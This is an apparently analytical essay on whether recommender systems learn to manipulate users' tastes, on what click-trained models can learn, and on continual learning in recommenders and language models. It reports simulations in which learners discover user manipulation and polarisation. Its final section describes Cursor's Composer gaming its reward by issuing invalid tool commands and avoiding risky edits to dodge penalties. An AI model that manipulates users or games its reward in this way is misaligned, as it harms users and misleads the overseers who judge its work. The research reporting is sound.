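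These results show that a standard learning method can discover manipulation by itself. They are much weaker evidence of how likely this is in practice, because the researchers made the users malleable and built in a reward for exploiting that. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive, and that not all real settings will be like that. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a crude program that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most successful source earned about as much reward as their learning program. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that their program kept learning to polarise users when a harmless policy was nearly as good. But the similar rewards also suggest that polarising users gained the program little, even in a simulation designed to allow it.

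Learning to change users' tastes is harder for real systems. YouTube's model counted rewards for 4 to 10 hours, so training would not have rewarded it for a change in taste that took weeks to increase viewing. The model would also have had to distinguish that increase from day-to-day changes in viewing that had other causes. It would be easier to learn to cause a change that happened within one evening.

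### Systems that look only at the next click

The main reply to Russell is that most recommenders aren't rewarded for planning such changes. A system trained to predict the next click gets no reward for later clicks, so its γ, in terms of the earlier example, is 0. It would never show a left-wing reader a right-wing article to gain more clicks later, because the reader is less likely to click on that article now.

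Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, accept this in principle but found that it can fail in practice. They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move and gets these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

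Defecting always earns half a point more in the present round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Cooperating therefore gives up some reward now for more later, like changing a user's tastes. A program trained only on the present reward should defect every time, even though it would then get −0.5 per round instead of 0.

Programs that used a basic form of reinforcement learning nearly always defected. Q-learning with γ set to 0, which gives future rewards no weight, should also have defected, but in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The program seldom changed its behaviour, so most of its data came from cooperating after cooperating (reward 0) and defecting after defecting (reward −0.5). This skewed sample made cooperation look better.

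A second layer of learning, called population-based training, had a stronger effect. Many copies of a program learn side by side, and the training procedure periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each copy may aim only for immediate points, but those that happen to cooperate collect more points over time, so the procedure keeps and copies them. With large populations, the programs often ended up cooperating.

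Krueger and colleagues saw a similar effect in a toy news recommender that only predicted which article a user would click on. They assumed that seeing an article makes users more interested in its topic, and that users come back more often if they like what they see. The users therefore changed even without the second layer. With it, the predictions became accurate sooner, but users' interests also shifted faster and further.

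Companies arguably have a similar second layer. Engineers at YouTube, and now software agents too, test new versions of the recommender on real users and keep the ones that perform best. If a version happened to make people easier to please, and the test lasted long enough for that to show, it could win without any planning by the model. This is an inference from the simulations, and nobody has demonstrated it on a real platform. The effect would also depend on how the company runs its tests. Krueger and colleagues found that moving the programs between different copies of the environment largely removed the problem in the prisoner's dilemma, because a program no longer benefited from its own investments. Regularly reassigning users to different versions might work similarly, though moving the programs didn't help in the toy news recommender.

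### An effect on users is not evidence of a plan

Ordinary data make it hard to tell whether a recommender influences people. If it shows more tennis videos to someone who already watches a lot of them, and they watch those too, the recommendations may have strengthened the person's interest or only reflected it. Field experiments can distinguish between the two by randomly assigning people to different rankings, so that the groups' prior interests differ only by chance.

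Live tests at YouTube and on RecoMind's streaming platform both found that a different selection of videos changed how much people watched. The more recent RecoMind test found a large effect. But both tests measured behaviour while the new recommender was running, so they can't show whether people's tastes had changed or the videos simply suited their existing tastes better. A company could test this by giving both groups the same recommender afterwards and checking whether any difference remained. In their 2022 paper on simulations, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

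Even a lasting change in people's tastes wouldn't show that the system had learned to produce it. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, preferences drifted even when the recommender picked items at random and so learned nothing. The recommender trained only on the next step pushed users in the same direction as the one trained to look further ahead, but less strongly. A feedback loop is enough to explain this. The system shows more of what people click on, people develop a taste for what they see, and they then click on more of it. AIhub's *AI and human autonomy* (2020), a summary of work by Burr and colleagues, warns that such loops could steer people away from what benefits them and reinforce compulsive habits. The harm could be as serious as if the system had planned it, but it would be poor evidence of sophisticated learning.

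Kasirzadeh and Evans give a precise test for whether a recommendation system has learned to exploit its influence on people. The test considers what the same system would do if it were trained in a world where recommendations have no effect on what people want later. If it would choose differently there in at least some situations, it has learned to exploit its influence; otherwise, the influence is a side effect. Psychologists test for learning in animals in a similar way, by removing a regularity and checking whether the behaviour changes.

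Nobody can remove the effect of recommendations on real people, so the comparison needs a simulator. One like RecoMind's, in which the user's general interests stay fixed, could serve as the world where recommendations have no lasting influence. The world where they do have lasting influence needs a model of how preferences change. Carroll and colleagues trained such a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, and it predicted their preferences almost as well as a method that was given the true rules. They hope to do the same with data from real users, whose preferences probably change in more complicated ways and can't be checked directly.

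## Can a system that sees only clicks and items learn anything general?

However much a recommender explores, it only gets more data of the same kind. In the simplest case, it receives user IDs, item IDs and a record of clicks, and it can only rank items. It therefore seems to have no data from which to learn about anything else.

### The argument from narrow contact

A film site and an online grocer could have customers who click in exactly the same pattern, so that everyone who liked *Alien* on the first site liked oat milk on the second. If both sites trained the same recommender on item IDs alone, they would end up with the same parameters, so nothing in the model would be specific to films or groceries.

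The argument is also that a recommender can experiment only on people's reactions to lists. A child who wonders whether a cup floats can put it in water, but a recommender can only show a different list and record the clicks.

Click data contain some information about what caused the clicks. For example, people click on umbrellas when it rains. If a shop's recommender also received each customer's town, it might learn that demand for item 512, an umbrella, tends to spread from west to east over a day or two. It would have learned something about the weather, but only in a form that helps it rank item 512. It could not connect the pattern with clouds, temperature or the word "rain".

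### Language models also have a single channel

A basic language model has equally narrow contact with the world. A program splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one an arbitrary number, and the model learns to predict the next number in a series. It would also learn the same patterns after a label swap that replaced each English word in the training text with its own invented word. Yet such models can write programs and prove theorems, so a single narrow channel does not by itself prevent general learning.

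The amount of data doesn't explain the difference either. Zhai, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, count each user action as a token. In slides about the work, Zhai and colleagues estimated that recommendation systems generate 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens a day. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model it released that year, on 15 trillion tokens in total.

One real difference between text and click data is their content. People write text to describe things, so the relations between words partly mirror the relations between those things. A click records only that somebody chose an item from the few on offer.

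Text models and click models also differ in what they have to get right to predict well. A model that can add will predict what follows "The train left at 9.40 and the journey took 35 minutes, so it arrived at" better than one that can't, and text contains countless cases like this from every subject people write about. A click model can get most of its accuracy from a good estimate of how often similar people click on similar things. Much of what that estimate misses is chance, since the same person might click on a video today and ignore it tomorrow.

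A click prediction is a narrow output, but making it perfectly would require a lot of understanding. To predict which of two new headlines a reader will prefer, a model would have to interpret both. A model that receives only item IDs doesn't receive the headlines, so it can't make this prediction until other readers have clicked. If this is right, the missing content in the input is a bigger obstacle than the narrow output, and a recommender that received the content should be able to learn more.

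### When the features miss what people care about

Zobel, Vázquez-Abad and Lin (2022), in *When proxy-driven learning is no better than random*, studied what happens when a system's description of the world leaves out what matters to the user. They simulated a film recommender with 100 categories that showed one user lists of 20 films. The recommender started with no information about the user and learned from clicks, using a bandit method that sometimes explored at random.

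The method worked when the user's tastes matched the categories. The user had a 75% chance of liking a film from any of 50 categories and a 50% chance of liking any other film, so the best possible list would contain 15 liked films on average. Over 1,000 lists, the recommender's lists averaged 14.95.

In a second simulation, the user liked only category 90 but didn't know what it was called, so they clicked on each film in turn until one from that category came up. The system counted every click as a sign of liking. Category 90 got a click whenever it appeared, but so did everything above it in the list. Many categories were therefore clicked every time they appeared, and the system broke ties by category number. Eventually, 20 lower-numbered categories filled the list, leaving out category 90. By the system's measure, the user liked all 20 films every time, when they actually liked none.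 Random lists would have included the right category one time in five.

In the third simulation, the user liked films from Spain, Mexico or Colombia, but the system had only labels such as "drama" and "comedy". Half the films in every category came from those countries. If the user clicked on some dramas, the system showed more dramas, although they were no more likely than comedies to be suitable. Each click also removed a film the user liked, and only half of the replacements were suitable, so the share of suitable dramas fell by about one percentage point per click. The system kept favouring the categories it had just depleted, and did slightly worse than a recommender that chose at random. When the simulation replaced every film shown, whether or not the user had liked it, the system still did no better than random.

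Zobel and colleagues conclude that a system can't detect such failures. This is clearest in the second simulation, where even a live comparison with random lists would have favoured the failing system, because it got more clicks. In the third, clicks matched satisfaction, so the same comparison would have shown that learning had brought no improvement. The system still couldn't have identified the cause, because it had no feature for a film's country.

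These results depend on the system learning from one person, using clicks as its only measure of success, having fixed categories, and picking films at random within each category. They also depend on the hidden category being spread evenly across the others. If Spanish films had been more common among dramas, clicks on dramas would have been informative.

Collaborative filtering can discover a category that its designers never thought of, much as it grouped *Alien* with *Blade Runner* without a label for science fiction. However, it can't place a film in that category until people have watched it, and it will probably miss a taste that few people share. A shop assistant also starts with incomplete knowledge of a customer, but can ask them what they like.

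### Memorising particular examples

To learn about items from clicks alone, a model has to store a lot about each one. *Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2022) describes a side effect of this at Alibaba, a Chinese e-commerce company. Engineers often train neural networks by passing through the same data many times. The accuracy of Alibaba's click model on new data rose during the first pass, then fell abruptly at the start of the second. This is a form of overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples at the expense of new ones. In image recognition, where training usually takes hundreds of passes, overfitting sets in gradually.

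Zhang and colleagues tried smaller networks, embeddings of only one number, and two standard remedies for overfitting, but none of them helped. The item IDs mattered much more. The dataset had about 10 million examples, and each candidate item's ID appeared in only 11 of them on average, compared with more than 1,200 for each product category. When they removed the IDs of the candidate items and of the items users had previously clicked, the sudden drop disappeared. But the resulting model predicted less accurately than one that used the IDs and trained for a single pass.

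Their explanation is roughly that, during the first pass, the embedding of a rare item comes to reflect the few examples that contained it, including whether they ended in a click. On this account, the embeddings partly reveal the outcomes of those examples in the second pass, and the layers above quickly come to rely on this. The embeddings hold no such information about new examples, so accuracy on those falls. In support of this, clicked and unclicked training examples suddenly became easier to tell apart at the start of the second pass, while test examples did not. Freezing the upper layers after the first pass also reduced the problem.

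In the first pass every example is new, so a model that gets better at predicting the next day's data has learned something that carries over and isn't only memorising. But the model did worse without the IDs, so for this job facts about individual products helped more than rules that apply to any product. Later researchers have looked for ways round the limit, including Liu, Fan and colleagues (2023) in *Multi-Epoch Learning for Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models*.

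### Replacing the ID with the content

Transfer means using what a system has learned on one task or domain to do better on another. A system can't directly transfer facts about item IDs to another site, because number 4,071 might be a tennis clip on one site and a sofa on the next. Headlines and pictures, however, mean much the same everywhere.

In *Where to Go Next for Recommender Systems?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether a recommender could do without IDs. They compared two versions of a model that predicts a user's next choice from earlier ones, changing only how it represented the items. One version learned an embedding for each ID. The other used an encoder, a neural network that turns a headline or picture into a list of numbers. Other researchers had already trained these encoders on large collections of text or labelled photographs.

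The table gives the share of tests in which the item that the user actually chose next was among the model's top ten.

| Data | Item IDs | Encoder left unchanged | Encoder trained further on the site's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 17.71% | 13.93% | 18.23% |
| Photos of clothes | 6.84% | 3.45% | 6.97% |
| Cover images of videos | 3.03% | 0.79% | 3.18% |

Representing items by their content worked as well as representing them by IDs, or slightly better, but only when the encoder was trained further on what the site's users had chosen. Encoders without this further training did much worse, especially with pictures. Learning to recognise objects doesn't teach an encoder who will want them, so it might represent two black dresses almost identically even if one sells to teenagers and the other to older women.

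Because of the extra training, the best image-based model took more than 100 times as much computing as the ID-based one. IDs also remained slightly better for items with at least 200 recorded interactions, and far better in a different type of recommender that didn't treat the user's choices as a sequence. Yuan and colleagues point out that an ID can stand for things a photo doesn't show. If a coat sells well because it is cheap, its embedding will reflect that, although the system never receives the price.

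### Treating actions like words

The largest recommenders have since borrowed heavily from the design of language models. Meta's HSTU, which Zhai and colleagues introduced in 2024, turns a person's history into a series of items and actions, such as "tennis clip, liked, jazz concert, skipped, second tennis clip". To rank the second tennis clip, the model predicts the action that comes next, much as a language model predicts the next word. To find candidates for ranking, it predicts the next item that the person will respond to well.

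The analogy isn't exact, because a language model of the time had a fixed vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, whereas a large platform has billions of items and adds more every minute. Zhai and colleagues therefore changed the transformer's attention mechanism, which sets how much each earlier element counts towards a prediction. The standard version converts these amounts into shares that add up to one, so three tennis videos out of six can look much like 300 out of 600. HSTU leaves out that step, which keeps more information about how strong an interest is. In a test on artificial data with a changing vocabulary, leaving it out raised how often the right item was in the top ten from 6.2% to 8.9%.

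Meta built versions with up to 1.5 trillion parameters, and its main measures of user response rose by 12.4% in live tests. Accuracy also kept improving predictably as training compute (the amount of calculation) increased about a thousandfold, a relationship researchers call a scaling law. Earlier recommenders, unlike language models, had gained little from extra compute.

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Kunlun*, extended this to Meta's ad models, which also depend on hundreds or thousands of facts that don't form a sequence, such as the user's age or details of the ad. Each layer of Kunlun has one block that processes the user's history and another that combines a summary of it with these other facts. Information flows in both directions, so the same series of clicks can have a different effect for a different user. The scaling law is:

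NE(C) = NE₀ − η log(C / C₀)

NE is the model's prediction error divided by the error from always predicting the average click rate, so lower is better. C is the compute, C₀ and NE₀ are the starting values, and η sets how fast NE falls. If NE started at 0.800 and fell by 0.002 for every tenfold increase in compute, it would reach 0.796 with 100 times the starting compute and 0.790 with 100,000 times. Such small steps matter commercially, and Zhai and colleagues regard a fall of 0.001 as significant.

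Kunlun roughly doubled η compared with Meta's previous best design, and Meta's main ad measures improved by 1.2%. Hou and colleagues trained every version for a single pass, as Alibaba did. They also found that letting each action in the history interact only with nearby ones saved a lot of computing without any loss of accuracy. Another part of the model still summarised the whole history, but the detailed relations between distant actions apparently contributed little. In a novel, by contrast, a reader may need to remember something that happened 200 pages earlier to understand a sentence.

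Zhai and colleagues suggested that HSTU might be the "ChatGPT moment" for recommendation. The comparison fits how these models scale, but not the range of tasks they can do. ChatGPT surprised people because one model could write poems, explain tax rules and correct computer code. HSTU's results concern finding and ranking items, and Kunlun's concern predicting clicks. As language models got better at predicting text, they also got better at many other tasks, because those tasks appear in text. Nobody has reported a similar effect for click models, and it is hard to say what it would look like, because they can't be asked to do anything else. In an August post on its ad-ranking models, Meta (2026) reported that the scaling law showed no sign of levelling off, but it claimed generality only in the sense that the design could extend to any ad-ranking task.

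### One model for all of Meta's ads

Some transfer takes place within advertising. Meta (2025) introduced GEM as a large model that improves its other ad models. *Meta's Generative Ads Model (GEM)* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a new version, built on Kunlun, that learns at once from all of Meta's ad surfaces, the places where ads appear, such as the Facebook feed or Instagram's short videos. Previously, each surface and each type of advertising goal had its own prediction system. GEM predicts both clicks and conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants) for all of them.

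GEM is too large to run each time someone opens an app. According to AdExchanger, it instead trains the smaller models that pick the ads. These models learn from both its predictions and its internal representations of each user's history.

Li and colleagues report that GEM raised conversions by 18.9% and the share of ads that people click on by 12%. These are large effects for a system that engineers had already spent years improving. But the new GEM is 2.5 times as complex as earlier versions, uses twice as much of each user's history and passes on more of what it learns. The figures don't separate these changes from the effect of combining the surfaces. They also come from Meta itself, and Rijo (2026), in *Meta says its GEM ads model lifted conversions 18.9% across its apps*, asks how much of this advertisers can check.

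Even if combining the surfaces accounted for much of the gain, the model may have learned something about how people respond to ads that holds on every surface, or it may just have more data on the same people. If someone looks at bicycle pedals on Instagram, that helps predict which ads they will respond to on Facebook, and using it requires no general skill. Testing GEM on a surface with new users and new ads would help distinguish the two explanations. In either case, the system is predicting responses to ads, which Chollet would class as local generalisation.

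### From IDs to descriptions

For new ads, Meta's GenRecs system uses language models to turn an ad's text and images into semantic tokens, which are codes that similar items share. Two ads for red cycling jerseys from different shops might have the same codes for colour and type of product but different ones for brand. Under the old system, they would have had unrelated ID numbers.

Matt Steiner, who runs Meta's ad ranking, told AdExchanger that it is more useful to link performance to a concept, such as gardening or a type of bike pedal, than to a particular ad, because ads and campaigns change constantly. With semantic tokens, the system can estimate who will like a new ad from how people responded to similar ones. This shortens the period of trial and error but, according to Steiner, doesn't remove it.

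GenRecs also includes a small model, similar in design to a language model, that predicts which ads would suit a person from what they have engaged with. Its suggestions are added to those of the older retrieval system, which still runs. Engineers at other companies describe a similar trend. According to *RecoGEM* (Qiu, 2026), the industry is moving from scoring candidate items to generating their identifiers step by step, and one such system has served apps with hundreds of millions of users for more than nine months.

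This is a recent change at Meta. In March 2026 its finance chief, Susan Li, said that language models were "not a big part of the work" in core ranking and recommendations, according to Digiday's *'Not a big part of the work'*. Meta was using them mainly to analyse the content of posts, and had gone further only on Threads, its text-based app. That month, Meta (2026) also announced that it was scaling up its ad models to the size and complexity of language models. Both statements can be true because a model can be similar to a language model in size and design without having learned any language.

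By July, Meta was running all public posts and short videos on Instagram and Facebook through language models to assess things like topic, tone and quality, according to Business Today's *Can't stop doomscrolling on Instagram?*. That month it also launched a "Generative Recommender" for ads. Common Thread Collective's *Meta's Generative Recommender Is Live* credits the launch with 15.7% more conversions on Facebook in early trials. AdExchanger gives the same figure for Meta's ranking improvements in general, so the language models' contribution is unclear. Li's March statement no longer describes how much Meta uses language models, but their best-documented role is still to describe items, while models trained on people's responses make the final choice.

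### Learned from clicks or imported?

GenRecs can relate a new jersey to an old one because a language model has learned about clothes from text and images. The system learns from clicks which people want such jerseys. It needs both kinds of knowledge to handle new items, but the kind that the old ID-based system lacked comes from the language model, not from clicks.

The same is true of a recent test of transfer between apps. Facebook's new Forum app had too little data to train a recommender of this type from scratch. *Exploring Forum Post Retrieval with Generative Modeling* (Tandon, 2026) describes using semantic codes learned from the main Facebook feed, along with data from Facebook Groups, and reports that the codes carried over to the new app, which ordinary item IDs can't do. But the codes came from a 3-billion-parameter language model that had learned a great deal before it was given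 any Facebook data. The two apps also belong to the same company and have similar content.

Imported knowledge also has limits. In their 2024 slides, Zhai and colleagues reported that a language model with no training on people's ratings scored 6.91 on a measure of how well it ranked films, while the best specialised recommender scored 18.9. A newer language model would probably narrow the gap, but it would still have no information about what similar viewers had enjoyed. Zhai and colleagues thought general knowledge helps mainly with new items, as Steiner found at Meta.

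Yuan and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to separating the two sources. They trained the same encoders on users' choices, once from random parameters and once from parameters already trained on text or photographs. They repeated this with only 50,000 users for each site.

| Data | All users, random start | All users, pretrained | 50,000 users, random start | 50,000 users, pretrained |
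|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 17.78% | 18.23% | 15.04% | 14.35% |
| Photos of clothes | 6.27% | 6.97% | 2.84% | 4.47% |
| Cover images of videos | 2.83% | 3.18% | 1.08% | 1.46% |

With data from all the users (between 400,000 and 630,000 per site), the encoders trained from scratch reached about 90% of the pretrained encoders' accuracy on images and 98% on headlines. They learned about pictures and words only by predicting what people would choose. With less data, pretraining helped much more on images but slightly reduced accuracy on headlines.

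This counts against the simplest form of the argument from narrow contact. Feedback as limited as a click or a purchase can teach a network a good deal about images, provided that it receives the images. But Yuan and colleagues tested the encoders only on recommendation, so their experiment can't show whether what the encoders learned from people's choices was general. An encoder that learned from clothing sales might pick up colour, cut and season, and still be unable to tell a dog from a bicycle.

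## Do they have a way of learning that large language models lack?

Unlike most language models, recommenders keep learning after their release, though what they learn from click data may be narrow. According to *Are we in a continual learning overhang?*, researchers who list what AI still needs for general intelligence often put continual learning first. If they are right, recommenders might already have an ability that more general systems still need.

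### The claim that AI stops learning on release

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that AI models learn "essentially nothing" once deployed. If a model no longer suits its surroundings, it doesn't adapt itself, and human experts have to build a new one from new data.

The paper compares this with how children learn. It calls learning by observation System A. Six-month-old babies can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces, apparently just from what they see around them. A language model's training on text is also this type of learning. System B is learning by action, which includes reinforcement learning. Babies roll and crawl before they walk, which they can't have copied from adults, and they find out what works by trial and error.

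Learning by observing and learning by acting can each help with the other's weaknesses. It is hard to tell causes from coincidences by observation alone, and a system that only observes cannot choose what data to collect next. Learning by acting takes a great many attempts, especially when there are many possible actions.

Children also switch between the two without help. A toddler with a new toy may bang it on the floor for a while, then watch what another child does with it. Dupoux and colleagues call the mechanism that controls this switching System M. In a machine, it would monitor signals such as uncertainty and prediction error, and use them to select what to learn from, when to act and when to replay old memories. At present engineers do this job by fixing the order of training in advance. They train a language model first on text and then with rewards.

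### How much of the complaint survives

As worded, the claim is false for many recommenders. Yandex Music's model and Google's ad models keep training as new data arrive, and a model that Kuaishou froze for a test became noticeably less accurate within an hour. Dupoux and colleagues did their work at Meta, which runs some of the largest recommenders, but they don't discuss these systems in their paper.

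In adaptive control, a close relative of continuously updated recommendation, engineers fix the structure of a controller and let it re-estimate some of its parameters as it runs. An autopilot might do this as an aircraft burns fuel and gets lighter. Dupoux and colleagues describe their own proposal as an extension of adaptive control to harder problems. A continuously updated recommender could be described in much the same way, since its design is fixed and its billions of parameters are adjusted as new data arrives.

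The complaint is stronger in its more detailed form, that current AI systems lack three abilities animals have. Recommenders have a limited version of at least two of these abilities.

| Ability | What recommenders can do | What engineers still do |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting their own training data | Some show items with uncertain value in order to collect data on them | Choose the features and how much to explore |
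| Switching between ways of learning | Very little, since most apply one update rule to every example | Choose the training method and schedule |
| Sensing their own performance | Google's 2013 ad model scored each prediction before learning from the result, and adjusted its step sizes to its past errors | Define the error, and notice when it no longer reflects what users want |

For example, a bandit algorithm that is uncertain about retired readers can explore more by showing them different headlines, but it can't choose to read about retirement instead.

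Engineers also choose what a recommender tries to achieve, but this can't be a decisive objection, because people would do the same for the agent that Dupoux and colleagues propose. Their design has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent learns throughout its life under a System M that never changes. The outer loop simulates many lives to search for the starting design that scores best on a fitness function that people write by hand.

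YouTube has a similar arrangement, with training as the inner loop and the search for better designs as the outer one. The main difference is that the proposed agent would filter its own data and set its own curriculum in the inner loop, while YouTube's recommender only adjusts its parameters. People would supply the agent with only the fitness function and the environments. So recommenders do learn after release, but mostly about things that engineers chose in advance.

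### Keeping the old while learning the new

Continual learning means learning new things throughout use without losing what was learned before. Frequent updates achieve only the first part. In a neural network, the same parameters help with many predictions, so a training step that improves the fit to today's examples can worsen the fit to last year's. Researchers call a severe loss like this catastrophic forgetting. People forget too, but Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that they forget gradually and often in ways that help them.

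Yoo, Kang and Tong (2025), in *Continual Recommender Systems*, explain how the problem arises in recommendation. A company might train a model on a year of data and then update it every week on that week's data alone. This takes much less computation than retraining on everything, but the model can fit recent behaviour too closely. Users who return after a break and those who like rarely chosen items are the most likely to notice.

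One remedy is replay, which mixes stored examples of old behaviour into the new training data. Storing everything is impractical, so the method needs a rule for what to keep. Some systems keep the most frequent interactions, and others keep those the model predicted wrongly.

The other main remedy, regularisation, discourages parameters from moving far from their earlier values. In its simplest form, training minimises:

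error on new data + λ × (new value − old value)²

Suppose a parameter that reflects someone's interest in jazz has the value 0.2, and this week's data alone would move it to 0.8. If the error grows with the square of the distance from 0.8, a λ (lambda) of 1 moves the parameter to 0.5, a λ of 5 moves it only to 0.3, and a λ of 0.2 moves it to 0.7. Yoo and colleagues describe methods that set this balance separately for each user, so that the model changes faster for people whose tastes are shifting than for people whose tastes are stable.

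Recommenders may also have some natural protection against forgetting, because so many of their parameters belong to a single user or item. A film's embedding does not change while nobody watches the film. But the network's shared layers continue to change, so the embedding may work less well with them by the time someone next watches it.

It is hard to say how much recommenders forget in practice. Yoo and colleagues review the methods but give no measurements. The tests at Kuaishou and ByteDance used the latest data, so a model could score very well on them even if it had lost everything it had learned from the previous winter's data.

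### Keeping up or building up

Forgetting isn't always a fault in a recommender, because much of what it has learned stops being true. Suppose 20% of a shop's visitors click on boots in winter and 2% do in summer. A model with a single number for the appeal of boots has to lower it every spring and raise it every autumn. Replaying old data wouldn't help much. With equal amounts of winter and summer data, the estimate would settle at 11%, which is wrong in both seasons.

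If the model also received the date, it could store both facts and use whichever applied. It would then have learned something lasting about boots, instead of relearning their popularity every year. But in most systems, an engineer has to supply the date.

A system that is building up knowledge should get better over time at a fixed test. In the experiment on stored video ratings described earlier, one method's predictions improved slightly as new ratings arrived, which is some evidence of this. At Kuaishou, where the test data kept changing, updates kept the model's accuracy steady. That is an achievement, but it looks more like keeping up with changing data than building up knowledge. ByteDance's Monolith suggests the same, since its general parameters needed updating much less often than those for particular users and items.

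The distinction isn't absolute. Learning which band a friend likes this year gives you knowledge, even though it will go out of date. But it doesn't help you understand the next friend, whereas learning how musical tastes usually develop might. Recommenders clearly do a lot of the first kind of learning after release, but the evidence that they do much of the second is weak.

### How a frozen language model adapts

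*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) describes how developers usually train a language model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. Freezing the model is useful because a safety test still applies to the version that people talk to.

A frozen language model can still adapt within a conversation, much as Pinterest's home page adapted to people's recent actions between retrainings, but the language model can adapt far more broadly. One recommender that Zobel and colleagues simulated could never detect that its user chose films by country, whereas a language model can pick this up from one sentence by the user.

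The adaptation doesn't last, though. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) notes that a model may infer from a user's complaint how to improve its answer, but loses the improvement once the complaint is no longer in its input. The model can get round this by writing notes for later sessions. *When Memories Get Good* predicts that such notes will become quite a useful form of continual learning during 2026 and 2027. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents that learn from feedback in use without changing their weights. GPT-6 Astra carried forward only its own notes on ARC-AGI-3, and its score suggests that this type of learning already works on some new tasks.

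As with the phone number in the notebook, it is open to question whether any of this counts as learning by the model. Dupoux and colleagues acknowledge that researchers are working on adaptation during use, but call the results minor variations on a rigid system, whereas a child can learn a whole language that way.

Notes also take up memory. Baseten's *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* (2026) points out that the memory a transformer needs while running grows with the length of its input and can soon exceed the size of the model itself. The company, which runs AI models for other businesses, concludes that lasting knowledge has to move into the weights.

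### Writing new facts into the weights

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) at Baseten's lab measured how much a model can retain, a month before *Different Feedback, Different Updates* addressed what it should retain. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, they trained a small open model on 20 invented facts, one after another. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They tested whether the model could use a fact as well as repeat it, for example by asking whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid if someone filled it with liquid nitrogen.

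In one version of the experiment, the model trained repeatedly on each fact in the same two formats. After the twentieth fact, it answered 1% of questions about the earlier ones correctly. In the other version, it trained on 24 varied examples of each fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences, and answered 46% correctly. The original model answered 91% correctly when the relevant fact was in its prompt, although the marking was more lenient.

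A further test showed that what mattered was how the model learned the later facts. O'Neill and colleagues taught it one fact and then ten more, and varied the training for each stage:

| Training on the first fact | Training on the ten later facts | Correct answers about the first fact |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | Repeated | 9.0% |
| Varied | Repeated | 7.8% |
| Repeated | Varied | 47.8% |
| Varied | Varied | 44.2% |

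Learning a fact thoroughly therefore did not protect it from careless training afterwards. But the forgotten facts had not entirely disappeared. Training had raised the probability the model assigned to a sentence stating each fact. Among the repeatedly trained facts on which the model now failed every question, typically 69% of that increase remained.

The model had only 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) has more encouraging results, partly because its goal is more modest. It uses what people write after receiving an answer. If someone replies "shorter, please", the model can produce a better answer with that message in its input. Training then makes the model more likely to give the better answer without the message. Training on real conversations this way improved the model's ability to follow instructions without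 harming its other abilities.

*WASP* (2026) comes closer to a recommender. It gives each user a small set of extra weights and carries a summary of their preferences from one update to the next. It updates the weights only when the model with them starts to predict the user's exchanges unusually badly compared with the model without them. Using surprise to decide when to learn is a small part of what System M is supposed to do. *Online Label-Free Gradient Matching for Continual Language Model Training* (2026) uses replay instead, keeping a handful of examples that stand in for all the data so far. It beat every competing method on average across five datasets, but the task was sorting texts into categories, which is nearly as narrow as filtering spam.

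In November 2026, a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights without any training program. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the best of eight sessions raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate.

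Language models' weights can therefore change during use, but there is no dependable way to change them thousands of times without damaging the model. Recommenders can be updated this often partly because people expect less of them. A video feed only has to predict this week's clicks, while a language model that learns a user's preferences must also keep its other abilities, such as doing algebra.

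### Cursor's suggestions

At least one company, Cursor, has trained language models on user behaviour almost as often as recommenders are trained. Its Tab model suggests what a programmer might type next in Cursor's program for writing software. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that the model handled more than 400 million requests a day in September 2025. Programmers accepted or ignored each suggestion, much as viewers click on a video or scroll past it.

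Cursor wanted to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance was at least 25%. Jain gives a simplified reward that achieves this. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises reward shows nothing otherwise. Nobody has to train a separate model to estimate p.

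The method needs data from the current model, because each update changes what the model suggests. YouTube handled the same problem by reweighting old records. Cursor instead released each updated model to users and collected new data, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mainly learned when to suggest nothing.

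*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar system for Composer, a Cursor model that carries out whole programming tasks. The system could produce a new version of the model every five hours. In a live test, programmers kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Jackson and colleagues prefer real users to simulated ones because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

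Learning from real users didn't prevent Composer from exploiting mistakes in its reward. When it gave a tool, such as one that reads files, an invalid command, the training system discarded the example. It therefore learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it would probably fail, since this avoided a penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed both problems and corrected the reward, so they still did this part of the learning for the model.

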